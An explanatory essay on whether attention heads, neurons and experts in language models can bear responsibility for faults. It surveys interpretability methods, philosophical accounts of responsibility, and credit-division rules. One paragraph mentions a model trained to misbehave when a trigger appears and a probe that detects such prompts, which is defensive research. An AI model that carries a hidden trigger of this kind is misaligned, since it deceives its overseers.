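# Do the parts of a neural network correspond to units of responsibility?

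## The parts of a language model and how their functions are tested

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples. Designers group the weights into named parts, such as layers, attention heads and experts, but training determines what each part does, and no specification records it. The names can make it seem that each part has its own job, like the brakes in a car, and that a fault belongs to the part whose job it was. Whether faults can be assigned this way matters to people who repair, audit or regulate these systems.

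Researchers test the functions of a network's parts through mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a trained network rather than its outputs alone. A component is a part that the network's designers specified. Most of the research concerns the transformer, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The tests are hard to understand without knowing how text moves through a transformer.

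### One token's path through a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For example, a competent model continues the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The model first swaps each token for a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector for the last token, "in", initially contains nothing about Italy. It then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3 had 96), and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). It is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far, and it does no processing of its own.

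Each layer has two stages. In the first, several attention heads operate in parallel. A head moves information between tokens. At the position of "in", it computes a weight for every token so far, mixes material from those tokens' vectors in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the vector for "in". This can carry information about the Colosseum to the last position, where the model makes its prediction. Separate sets of learned parameters control which tokens a head draws from and what it copies from them.

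The second stage is the feed-forward network, which processes each position on its own. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long. It then passes each number through a simple function that suppresses negative values, and compresses the result back to the original length. The numbers in the longer list are the neurons.

After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with one stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score, the logit, and a last step turns the logits into probabilities. In symbols, with r for the running vector as it enters a layer and r′ for the vector as it leaves:

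r′ = r + attention(r) + feed-forward(r + attention(r))

The formula omits a rescaling step called layer normalization. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also omit it in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, reasoning that for any one input the step does little more than reweight the contributions.

Every layer only adds to the vector, so the final vector is the starting vector plus the output of every head and every feed-forward network. A logit is a weighted sum of the final vector's entries, so it can also be split into a contribution from the starting vector and one from each component. This is a large part of why transformers seem so open to analysis by parts.

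However, the ledger lists what each component added but not what that addition depended on. In the formula, the attention term also appears inside the brackets of the feed-forward term, so the feed-forward output can depend on attention. In an example where the vector is a single number, r is 1, attention adds 2, and the feed-forward network outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 2, or else 0. Its input is 3, so it adds 1, and the total is 4. Attention's entry in the ledger is 2. Without attention, the feed-forward input drops to 1, its output drops to 0, and the total drops to 1. Removing attention therefore lowers the total by 3, although its entry is 2. In a real model, every later component can depend on every earlier one in this way.

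Later components can also undo what earlier ones added. Elhage and colleagues point out that room in the residual stream is scarce, because halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the layers below contain about a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. They saw hints that some heads and neurons free up room by subtracting information that is already there.

### Layers with experts

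Many large models replace the single feed-forward network in a layer with a set of parallel ones, the experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. The design is a mixture of experts, and its main attraction is cost, since the model can hold many weights while using only a fraction of them at a time. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write the layer's output for an input x as

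y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is the weight that the router gives it, which is zero for every expert it leaves out. Suppose a layer has four experts and uses two per token. The router is a small learned map that gives each expert a score. It keeps the top two and converts their scores into weights that add up to 1.

| Expert | Router score | Weight g | Output E(x) | Added to y |
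|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | not computed | nothing |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.73 | (4, 0) | (2.92, 0) |
| 3 | −1.0 | 0 | not computed | nothing |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.27 | (1, 2) | (0.27, 0.54) |

The layer adds (3.19, 0.54) to the residual stream. For the next token the router might pick experts 1 and 3. Real models differ in the share of experts they run on each token. Mixtral-8x7B runs a quarter of them, and Qwen3-30B-A3B about 6%. An expert with a high weight may still contribute little, because its output may be close to zero, so Herbst and colleagues measure an expert's activity by the weight multiplied by the length of the output vector. The designers chose the name "expert", but researchers have to find out afterwards what the experts come to specialize in.

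### Several concepts in one neuron

Neurons in language models seem rarely to stand for just one concept, which makes their functions harder to find. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a single neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. For Barez and colleagues, a neuron is polysemantic only if changing its value also alters the model's behaviour on each of the unrelated concepts.

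The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. For example, two neurons can store three concepts placed at equal angles around a circle: city names at (1, 0), dates at (−0.5, 0.87), and code at (−0.5, −0.87). To read a concept, the network multiplies the current vector by that concept's direction entry by entry, adds the products, and sets negative results to zero. When only a city name is present, the vector is (1, 0), so the city reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which become zero. The two neurons can therefore represent the three concepts without loss when only one is present at a time.

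The scheme breaks down when concepts occur together. If a city and a date are both present, both readings fall to 0.5. If all three concepts are present, their vectors cancel to zero. Superposition is therefore useful only if the concepts seldom occur at the same time.

Setting the first number to zero switches off the first neuron. The city reading vanishes, and the date and code readings each drop from 1 to 0.75. If we measured only the city reading, the neuron would look like the city neuron. Switching off any single neuron in this small system damages more than one concept.

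Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks learn such arrangements by themselves. They trained a network to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones in separate dimensions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon. It is still a hypothesis that polysemantic neurons in large language models have the same cause. Barez and colleagues cite work in which such neurons formed even though there were enough neurons for every concept.

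A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network used to separate overlapping directions. Researchers train it on the activations (the internal values) at one place in the model under study. Its first half turns each activation vector into a list of numbers several times as long, and its second half rebuilds the vector from the list. Training penalizes errors in the rebuilt vector and the total size of the numbers in the list. The second penalty pushes most of the numbers to zero, so only a few entries are active for any one token. Each entry, or feature, has its own direction. In the toy case, a good SAE would turn the two numbers back into three. A person or another model then reads the texts on which a feature is active and proposes a label for it. The label can be wrong, and a second training run can produce different features.

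### Testing what a part does

The easiest method is to read a component's activity, by listing the texts on which a neuron is most active or plotting which tokens an attention head draws from. Researchers once treated attention plots as explanations because the plots often match what a human reader would consider relevant. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review the experiments that ended this practice. Very different attention patterns led to the same predictions, and some heads with readable patterns turned out to be dispensable. Reading activity is therefore useful for forming hypotheses about a component's function, but it is poor evidence that they are correct.

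Probing tests whether a component's activations contain particular information. A researcher collects activations for sentences with and without a property, such as past tense, and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain the information. The model may not use it, however, because activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later component uses. A probe can also fail when the information is present but in a form too complicated for the classifier. A more powerful probe might detect it, but might also learn to predict the property from unrelated clues. Researchers commonly check for this by training the same kind of probe on random labels and measuring how much better it does on the real ones.

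For some purposes, it is enough to know that information is present in a model. Barez and colleagues describe a model trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. A simple linear probe separated triggered from normal prompts almost perfectly, although the examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. The probe is useful as an alarm, but it doesn't identify which component produces the misbehaviour.

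To find out what a component causes, researchers intervene on it. In ablation, they replace its output with zeros or with its average over many texts, then measure what changes. If performance on a task falls, the component was necessary for that task in that model, at least under that replacement. Barez and colleagues score these effects. Necessity is the share of performance lost, so a head whose removal cuts a task score from 90 to 45 has a necessity of 0.5. Specificity is the effect on the target task divided by the total effect on all the tasks tested. If removing the same head does equal damage to ten tasks, its specificity for each is only 0.1, and it would be odd to call it the head for any one of them. A polysemantic head can easily produce that result. To test sufficiency, researchers replace everything except the component. According to the survey, even whole groups of components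 identified as the mechanism of a behaviour usually explain 60–80% of it.

A component may matter to the Colosseum prompt because it helps process English, factual statements or landmarks, and ablation disrupts all of these functions at once by zeroing the component. Activation patching, as described in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), is more selective. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing one component's output with the saved one. The researcher measures how much the scores of "Paris" and "Rome" change, then repeats the test for the next component. The prompts differ only in the landmark, so a change in the scores suggests that the component deals with the landmark.

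The direction of a patch can change which components look necessary. Suppose the right answer depends on component A and component B both working. Patching in a value from a run on the wrong prompt at either one breaks the answer, so both look necessary. But restoring only A's correct value in a run on the wrong prompt doesn't help, because B is still wrong. If the model needs only one of the two, breaking A has no effect, while restoring A alone brings the answer back. A researcher who ran only one of these experiments could call the same component essential or idle depending on how it is connected to the others. Real transformers do contain components that can substitute for each other, including backup heads that take over when another head is disabled.

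Patching also does not detect components that handle what the two prompts share. Heimersheim and Nanda give the pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between these prompts finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but misses any that handle political leadership or the fact that the answer should be a country. The results hold only for the prompts tested.

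A deeper weakness of both kinds of intervention is that they put the model into states it might never enter by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that this happens often, across a wide range of methods. It can be harmless, but in constructed examples an intervention activated a normally inactive pathway and still produced the result that the researcher's hypothesis predicted. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that how common this is in practice remains disputed. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) points to evidence that results also depend on the replacement value, the measure of performance and the texts used for reference. An ablation result deserves little weight if it comes without these details and without a comparison against removing random components of the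 same size.

Direct logit attribution multiplies a component's output by the stored vector for "Rome" to get that component's direct contribution to the score of "Rome", apart from the effect of the rescaling step. The method is fast, requires no intervention, and covers every component in one run. It leaves out any effect a component has through later components.

Direct logit attribution can also credit a component with work it did not do. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied a four-layer model that completes "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with "bottom". Attribution gave one head in the first layer substantial credit for preferring "bottom" to "top". They then fed that head unrelated text 300 times in place of the cupboard sentence. Its credit stayed the same, whereas other high-scoring heads lost theirs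 under the same treatment. The head's output pointed towards "bottom" whatever the text was about. Six of the eight heads in the third layer then removed about 90% of that output from the residual stream, so negative scores for other components offset most of the first head's positive score. This is one head in one small model, and Janiak and colleagues do not claim that the pattern is general. They advise running attribution over many varied prompts and checking it with patching.

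## What would make a part a unit of responsibility

Even if every test shows that a head raised the score of a wrong answer, the tests establish only that the head helped cause the error. Holding a part responsible the way people hold a ship's captain or a brake maker responsible takes more than causation, since a storm can cause a shipwreck without being responsible for it in that sense.

### Hart's four senses

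The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of "responsible" with a story about a drunken sea captain. *Hart's Senses of 'Responsibility'* (Boxer, 2014), a chapter in Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*, sets out and criticizes his scheme. The captain's position made him responsible for the safety of everyone aboard (role responsibility). He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship (causal responsibility), though he blamed the winter storms. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions (capacity responsibility), despite rumours that he was insane. The courts held him responsible for his negligence and for the loss of life and property (liability responsibility).

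An attention head or an expert can bear causal responsibility, as a storm can, but it cannot have capacity responsibility. *Responsibility without consciousness* (Lacey, 2015) describes Hart's version of capacity as two abilities, to grasp the considerations that bear on an action and to direct one's own behaviour. *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* (Gardner, 2008) starts from something simpler, the ability to explain oneself by offering a justification or an excuse, even a bad one. A man who is pushed into someone else has no reasons to give for the collision, because he was only an object in it. A head is always in that position. One can ask a whole chatbot why it gave an answer, and argue about whether its reply counts as an explanation, but one cannot ask a head.

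Parts of a neural network can't be held liable, for a related reason. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) repeats co-author Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 comparison of blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The paper combines her account with that of the political scientist Mark Bovens, who treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court or an oversight committee. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can question and judge the actor and sometimes impose sanctions. An expert subnetwork in a language model can't appear before a forum or pay damages.

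Role responsibility is harder to rule out. Hart's broad sense of "role" covers two friends on a mountaineering trip who agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps. Nobody makes such an agreement about the experts in a layer. One could reply that a heart has the job of pumping blood, though nobody assigned it, because pumping kept animals alive and so hearts persisted. Training may likewise have strengthened an attention head because it copied names, in which case the head malfunctions when it fails to copy one. This reply seems reasonable, but it needs evidence about why training shaped the head as it did, and ablating the head in the finished model shows only what it does now. The reply also supports only a standard for judging the head's performance, which is less than a duty.

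### Modules with and without a designer

Software designers have long assigned roles to parts of a program. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, treated a module as "a responsibility assignment rather than a subprogram". He started from a 1970 textbook's claim that programmers could trace errors to specific modules, and complained that such accounts usually left out how to choose the modules.

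Parnas compared two ways of dividing a small indexing program into modules. The program takes lines of text, repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, and lists all the resulting versions alphabetically. For example, "red wine sauce" also yields "wine sauce red" and "sauce red wine". One division follows the order of processing, with modules for input, shifting, alphabetizing and output, and a fifth to control them. In the other, each module hides a design decision from the rest, such as how the computer stores the lines. If the programmers decide to stop packing four characters into each unit of memory, they have to change every module in the first division but only the line storage module in the second.

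The two divisions could nevertheless produce identical running programs. They differ in how they assign work and in the descriptions people use to change and understand the program. A neural network's file of trained weights is a running program without those descriptions. Programmers write the code for attention, and a manager can hold them to a specification of it, so that code can be a module in Parnas's sense. But the heads in a layer normally run the same code and differ only in their trained weights, so a researcher has to discover that a particular head copies names.

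Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) offers a way to look for modules without asking what a designer intended. It calls a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them. Simon's example is a building with perfect outside insulation, good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within each room will have nearly the same temperature after a few hours, but the rooms may still differ. After several days, the whole building will be at almost one temperature. Each room behaves almost independently of the others over short periods. Over long periods, it responds only to their overall temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the building.

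A trained network could have this property whether or not its designers intended it. Simon noted that almost no conceivable systems have it, but he thought it common in nature and used a story about two watchmakers to explain why. Both make watches of 1,000 parts and must put down their work when the telephone rings. One builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, so an interruption undoes only the subassembly he is working on. The other's whole unfinished watch falls apart each time. Simon estimated that if the chance of interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, the second watchmaker would need about 4,000 times as long per watch. Complex things therefore form much faster when they grow out of stable smaller things.

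Ordinary training starts with all of a network's parts in place and adjusts them together, rather than building the network this way. Simon's argument therefore gives little reason to expect near-decomposability in the result, and researchers have to measure whether it is there. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a later commentary, adds that non-linear interactions make it harder to separate the influence of connected subsystems, because small differences can have large effects. Transformers have many such interactions, like the one between attention and the feed-forward network in the earlier arithmetic example.

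*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions whether a network has one correct division into parts. It notes that neurons and attention heads often don't match meaningful functions, and suggests judging a division by how well it serves a purpose, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception, as biologists study organs for some purposes and cells for others. This is sensible advice for science, but it makes fault harder to assign, because two auditors could divide the same model in two defensible ways and attribute the same error to different parts. A software team avoids this problem by choosing one division in advance and assigning work according to it.

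### Five tests

These ideas suggest five tests that a part should pass before anyone treats it as a unit of responsibility:

1. Coherence: the part has one function that a person can describe.
2. Exclusivity: no other part also performs that function.
3. Stability: the part keeps the function across inputs and across versions of the system.
4. Separability: engineers can remove or repair the part without disturbing the rest.
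5. An answerable party: a person or firm made the part or controls it, and has to answer for it.

Most parts of most machines pass these tests only to a degree. A car's brake pads do well on all five, though the engine can also slow the car. How much it matters if a part fails a test depends on the purpose. A mechanic can replace a faulty circuit board without knowing what it does, so some repairs need separability but not coherence. An auditor who wants to check one function in each release needs coherence and stability.

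A part can affect the output without being coherent. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal relevance (changing the part changes the behaviour) from causal role (what the part contributes to the computation). In their example, suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain impairs its song at once, but permanent damage to the same region causes only temporary problems. The sudden silencing also disrupts circuits downstream, so its effect is a poor guide to what the region does by itself. They recommend stating the operation that a component supposedly performs, then predicting which internal quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave unchanged.

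Exclusivity is difficult to check one part at a time. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice preparing a movement, in which activity in both halves of the brain predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the right pattern, but when they silenced both, the pattern did not recover before the waiting period ended. Either half could maintain the plan and restore the other, so silencing only one half would have made it look dispensable.

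A function can also be more stable than the parts that perform it. Hu and colleagues cite work on language models in which the overall algorithm for a task stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the components that ran it changed. An audit that identifies a faulty attention head could therefore be out of date after further training, even if the model still makes the same mistake in the same general way.

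The part must also be separable, because finding the right part does not ensure a clean repair. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers can identify a mechanism, confirm it by intervention, and still fail to control the behaviour reliably. One reason is that other components may compensate for the change. An edit that works on one model may also fail on another.

Unlike the other tests, the test of an answerable party concerns people. The heads inside one model pass it easily, but the same firm usually trained all of them, so knowing who answers for a head doesn't help identify the faulty one. The test distinguishes parts only when different people or organizations supply or control them, and the law has its own definitions of a component for such cases.

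### Three parts and three ways to divide the credit

Even with a complete and accurate description of how the parts interact, there may be no single answer to how responsible each one is. Suppose a model answers correctly if part A and at least one of parts B and C work. A might identify the landmark in a question, while B and C can each retrieve the city it is in. Suppose also that all three work on a particular question, and the model answers it correctly.

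Single ablation switches off one part at a time. The answer is wrong without A, so A scores 1. B and C each score 0, because the answer is still right when only one of them is off. An engineer who deleted both B and C because they scored 0 would break the model.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, designed a measure that handles such backups. It asks how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on the part in question. If the smallest such number is k, the part's degree of responsibility is

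1/(k + 1)

and a part that is not a cause at all gets 0. Their main example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, any one of the six voters could have reversed the result, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one more vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In the three-part model, the answer already depends on A, which gets 1. It would depend on B if C were off. That takes one change, so B gets 1/2, and so does C.

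These degrees are not shares, and here they add up to 2. Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s for dividing the gains of a cooperative game, do add up to the total. The calculation starts with every part off and switches the parts on one by one, crediting each with the change it makes on arrival. It then averages over all possible orders. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, who apply the method to real experts among other units, give the formula

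φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where n is the number of parts, the sum runs over all n! orders, S is the set of parts already on when part i arrives, and v is the value of the outcome. In the example v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With three parts there are six orders:

| Order of switching on | Part that makes the answer right |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
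| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A makes the difference in four of the six orders, so its value is 2/3. B and C each do so in one order, so each has a value of 1/6.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

None of the rules is wrong. Single ablation shows which parts would break the model if removed now, and the degree of responsibility reflects how close each part is to being critical. Shapley values are the only division that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, parts that contribute equally get equal shares, a part that never adds anything gets nothing, and the shares for two games combined are the sums of the shares in each. Anyone who accepts these conditions must accept Shapley values, but fault-finding may not require all four conditions.

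*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the degree of responsibility broadly matches how people allocate responsibility. However, *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) objects that a measure of this kind can ignore information. In its example with three players, players 1 and 3 are jointly responsible for an outcome, and so are players 2 and 3. If a player's degree depends only on the size of the smallest responsible group containing that player, all three players get 1/2, even though player 3 belongs to both groups. A Shapley-based value takes every such group into account.

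Small changes in the description of the system also change the scores. Suppose C is a true backup that stays idle as long as B works. Chockler and Halpern discuss the same structure with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's would have. If the description records only who threw, both throws are causes with a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If it also records whose rock hit, Suzy gets 1 and Billy gets 0. But Suzy gets 1 only if we allow the odd case in which she doesn't throw and Billy's accurate throw still misses. If we rule that out, she gets 1/2. By the same reasoning, the idle C gets 0, and B gets 1 if a researcher may hold C idle while switching B off, a combination that might never occur in normal use. Otherwise B gets 1/2.

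Each part's share also depends on how the boundaries between parts are drawn. If B and C are two heads in one layer, and an auditor counts the layer as a single part, the answer requires both A and that layer. Whichever is added second makes the difference, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Counting the two heads as one part therefore raises their combined share from 1/3 to 1/2 without any change to the model.

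We also can't tell from the numbers how a part works. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge this about Shapley values, and add that individual contributions can't show whether two units duplicate each other. Redundancy also lowers each part's degree of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern note that engineers who want a fault-tolerant system should make sure that no component has a high degree of responsibility. If any one of three parts can produce an outcome, each has a degree of only 1/3, and the system survives two failures.

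None of the three rules depends on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge in a separate measure called blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should expect an action to have, given their beliefs beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and one of them has live bullets without knowing it. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but if each thinks the live bullets are equally likely to be in any of the rifles, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. For a language model, the relevant beliefs are those of the people who built or used it. Chockler and Halpern also leave out intentions and alternative actions, which they consider necessary for moral judgements.

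Studies of failed teams of AI agents often use another rule, which blames the earliest decisive error. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) compares his definition of causation with the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. A, B and C would all count as causes under this test, since A and B are together sufficient, as are A and C.

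### From functions to faults

The idea that a network's faults belong to its parts can now be written as an argument with six premises:

1. Each part has a function.
2. No other part performs the same function.
3. The part keeps its function across inputs and versions.
4. When the output is faulty, some part has failed to perform its function.
5. Researchers can tell which part failed.
6. Engineers can repair that part without disturbing the rest, or someone has to answer for it in particular.

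The conclusion is that people can usefully attribute faults to parts. The first three premises are that every part passes the tests of coherence, exclusivity and stability. If only some parts pass, the conclusion applies only to those. A polysemantic neuron fails the coherence test, and a head with a backup fails the exclusivity test. Hu and colleagues would add that choosing heads, neurons or anything else as the relevant parts is itself a hypothesis.

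The fourth premise can fail even if every part has a clear function. Suppose a model's training texts repeat a false claim about a landmark. A head that retrieves what the texts say about the landmark will be working perfectly when it retrieves the false claim. The fault lies in the texts or in the decision to train on them. Cooper and colleagues describe a skin cancer detection system that its developers expect to be right 94% of the time. If it meets that expectation, it still gets 6% of cases wrong, and each mistake may harm a patient without any part having malfunctioned.

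The fifth premise depends on the rule for dividing credit, and this problem arises with failures as much as with successes. Suppose A works but B and C are both broken. Repairing either one would restore the right answer, so an engineer could name B, C or both as the fault. The choice would probably depend on which was easier to fix.

The sixth premise joins two claims, that engineers can repair a part and that someone in particular must answer for it, and either may be true without the other. Cooper and colleagues also point out that institutions can hold people accountable for a harm they did not directly cause, because they have the money to pay, can explain what happened, or hold a certain position. Such a rule could require the developer of the cancer detector to compensate a patient even if the first five premises were all false, and the patient would not have to show which head was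 at fault.

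## Attention heads in GPT-2 small and Claude Haiku 3.5

Attention heads offer some of the best evidence that a network's parts have jobs, because researchers have found the same few kinds of head in many models. The best known is the induction head, which continues a repeated pattern. Suppose "Harry Potter" appears in a text and "Harry" appears again later. At the second "Harry", an induction head finds and copies the token that followed the first "Harry", which raises the score of "Potter". The induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records the preceding token at each position. Ablating induction heads largely stops a model from completing such patterns, as He, Wang and colleagues note in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025).

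Some induction heads match more loosely. In *HeadVis* (2026), Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic looked for induction heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, a 2024 Anthropic model. HeadVis is their tool for viewing what a head does across a large body of text. Induction heads in early layers mostly copied literally, but one in a later layer handled rhyme. At "gleam", it drew from the line break after an earlier "dream". An SAE-like breakdown of its inputs showed that it had matched the "ee" sound at the end of a line, then copied the line break as a literal induction head would. Other heads matched words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle". One sentence still describes all of these heads: they find an earlier match and copy what came next. Induction heads therefore do well on the test of coherence.

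### The circuit that completes a sentence with a name

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it predicts "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested it on more than 100,000 sentences like this, and it gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. They then worked backwards from the output, patching the paths between components to see which heads mattered. They found a circuit (a group of connected components that performs a task) of 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

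| Class | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Record at "went" that the token before it was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | Detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before, and where |
| Induction heads | Detect the same repetition by way of the record at "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name (S stands for subject) |
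| Name movers | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the end of the sentence |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they draw from |
| Backup name movers | Copy the name if the regular name movers are off |

Wang and colleagues had good evidence for some of these titles. When they passed names through the copying weights of each of the three name movers, the same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average, the gap between the logits of the two names was still 87% of its original size. They did not intervene on the feed-forward networks, so the 26 heads are not a complete account of the task.

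Wang and colleagues also induced errors by inserting a sentence that repeats the other name, "Mary had a good day", just before the one in which John gives something away. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated John instead. The circuit works by discarding the repeated name, but here both names are repeated. It is hard to say which head failed, since the duplicate-token heads should detect both repetitions. The output is wrong even though no part seems to have broken down, but Wang and colleagues caution that they don't fully understand what happens in these sentences.

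In this circuit, the induction heads' output serves as a pointer to the first "John", whereas ordinary induction at the second "John" would predict "went". Someone who knew only that these were induction heads would be wrong about what they do in this task.

Wang and colleagues could not say exactly what the pointer contained. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* that it mostly records whether the repeated name came before or after the word "and". They changed the names and added filler text that shifted every position, but kept each name on the same side of "and". Feeding in the relevant attention outputs from these altered prompts preserved 93% of the gap between the names. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", 43% remained. The original description was right about the signal's purpose but too general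 about its content.

### Backup heads and self-repair

To check that they had found every name mover, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once. The gap between the names fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun to copy the name. The researchers labelled the eight strongest of these as backups. Before the knockout, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers. The other four varied more, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages fault tolerance.

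If an engineer had started by removing the three name movers, the small drop would have suggested that they hardly mattered. The backups are even easier to miss, because removing one of them from the intact model may change almost nothing. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a fully dormant backup can match a useless head in its activity, its local effect on the output and the result of ablating it alone. The two differ only once something else is removed. A head whose removal has no effect may therefore still have a role, and testing each head separately in the intact model can't rule this out.

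Gong and colleagues instead measure each head's effect before and after removing a chosen set of main heads, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. In GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers cut the gap between the names, originally 2.57, by 0.28. Removing the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. Their ranking placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best method that used only the intact model and 50% for guessing. Their ranking's figure fell to 40% when they instead removed other trios of heads that did similar damage, so these backups seem to compensate for the name movers in particular.

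The method works only if someone already knows the main heads. Gong and colleagues also tried it on eight other models, where the heads it picked completed circuits better than random sets of the same size. This result is weaker because those models had no documented list of backup heads to check against.

Self-repair occurs in more than one sentence pattern. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated a whole layer of attention heads, a later layer appeared to compensate. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that self-repair also follows the ablation of single heads, on ordinary text and in several families of models. They compared what a head directly adds to the score of the correct token with how much ablating the head lowers that score. If a head adds 0.5 but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, later processing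 has repaired 0.3.

The repair was usually incomplete. For the same head, it varied widely from token to token, and sometimes it exceeded the head's own contribution, so the prediction improved without the head. Rushing and Nanda think circuit research can still work despite this. A few heads matter far more than the rest, so researchers can usually still spot them when ablation understates their effects. The repair is a bigger problem for anyone trying to measure how much a head contributed to one particular error.

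Some of what looks like repair comes from layer normalization, the rescaling step, rather than from another part taking over. Layer normalization divides the running vector by a number that depends on the vector's length. Removing a head tends to shorten the vector, so this step amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough.

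Another cause is that later components often cancel part of what earlier ones add. In one of their examples, an early component adds 1 to a score and a later one subtracts 0.7 in response, leaving 0.3. If an engineer removes the early component, the later one has nothing to cancel, so the total falls to 0, a drop of 0.3 rather than 1. The later component has merely stopped subtracting, though it looks as if something replaced the missing 0.7.

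Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is the general explanation of self-repair. They studied how four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect. Instead of simply deleting that signal, they turned it down by degrees and measured how much other parts contributed at each step. If a backup switches on when the main signal fails, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. Instead, the contributions followed straight lines:

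E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the main signal (1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal is gone, −1 when it is reversed), "own" is what the part contributes without that signal, and γ is fixed for each part. A part with a negative γ is a counterweight, which opposes the signal in normal operation and opposes it less as the signal weakens. Of the 81 testable neurons and other directions, 68 fitted a line with a clear slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads fitted the law, and all seven were counterweights.

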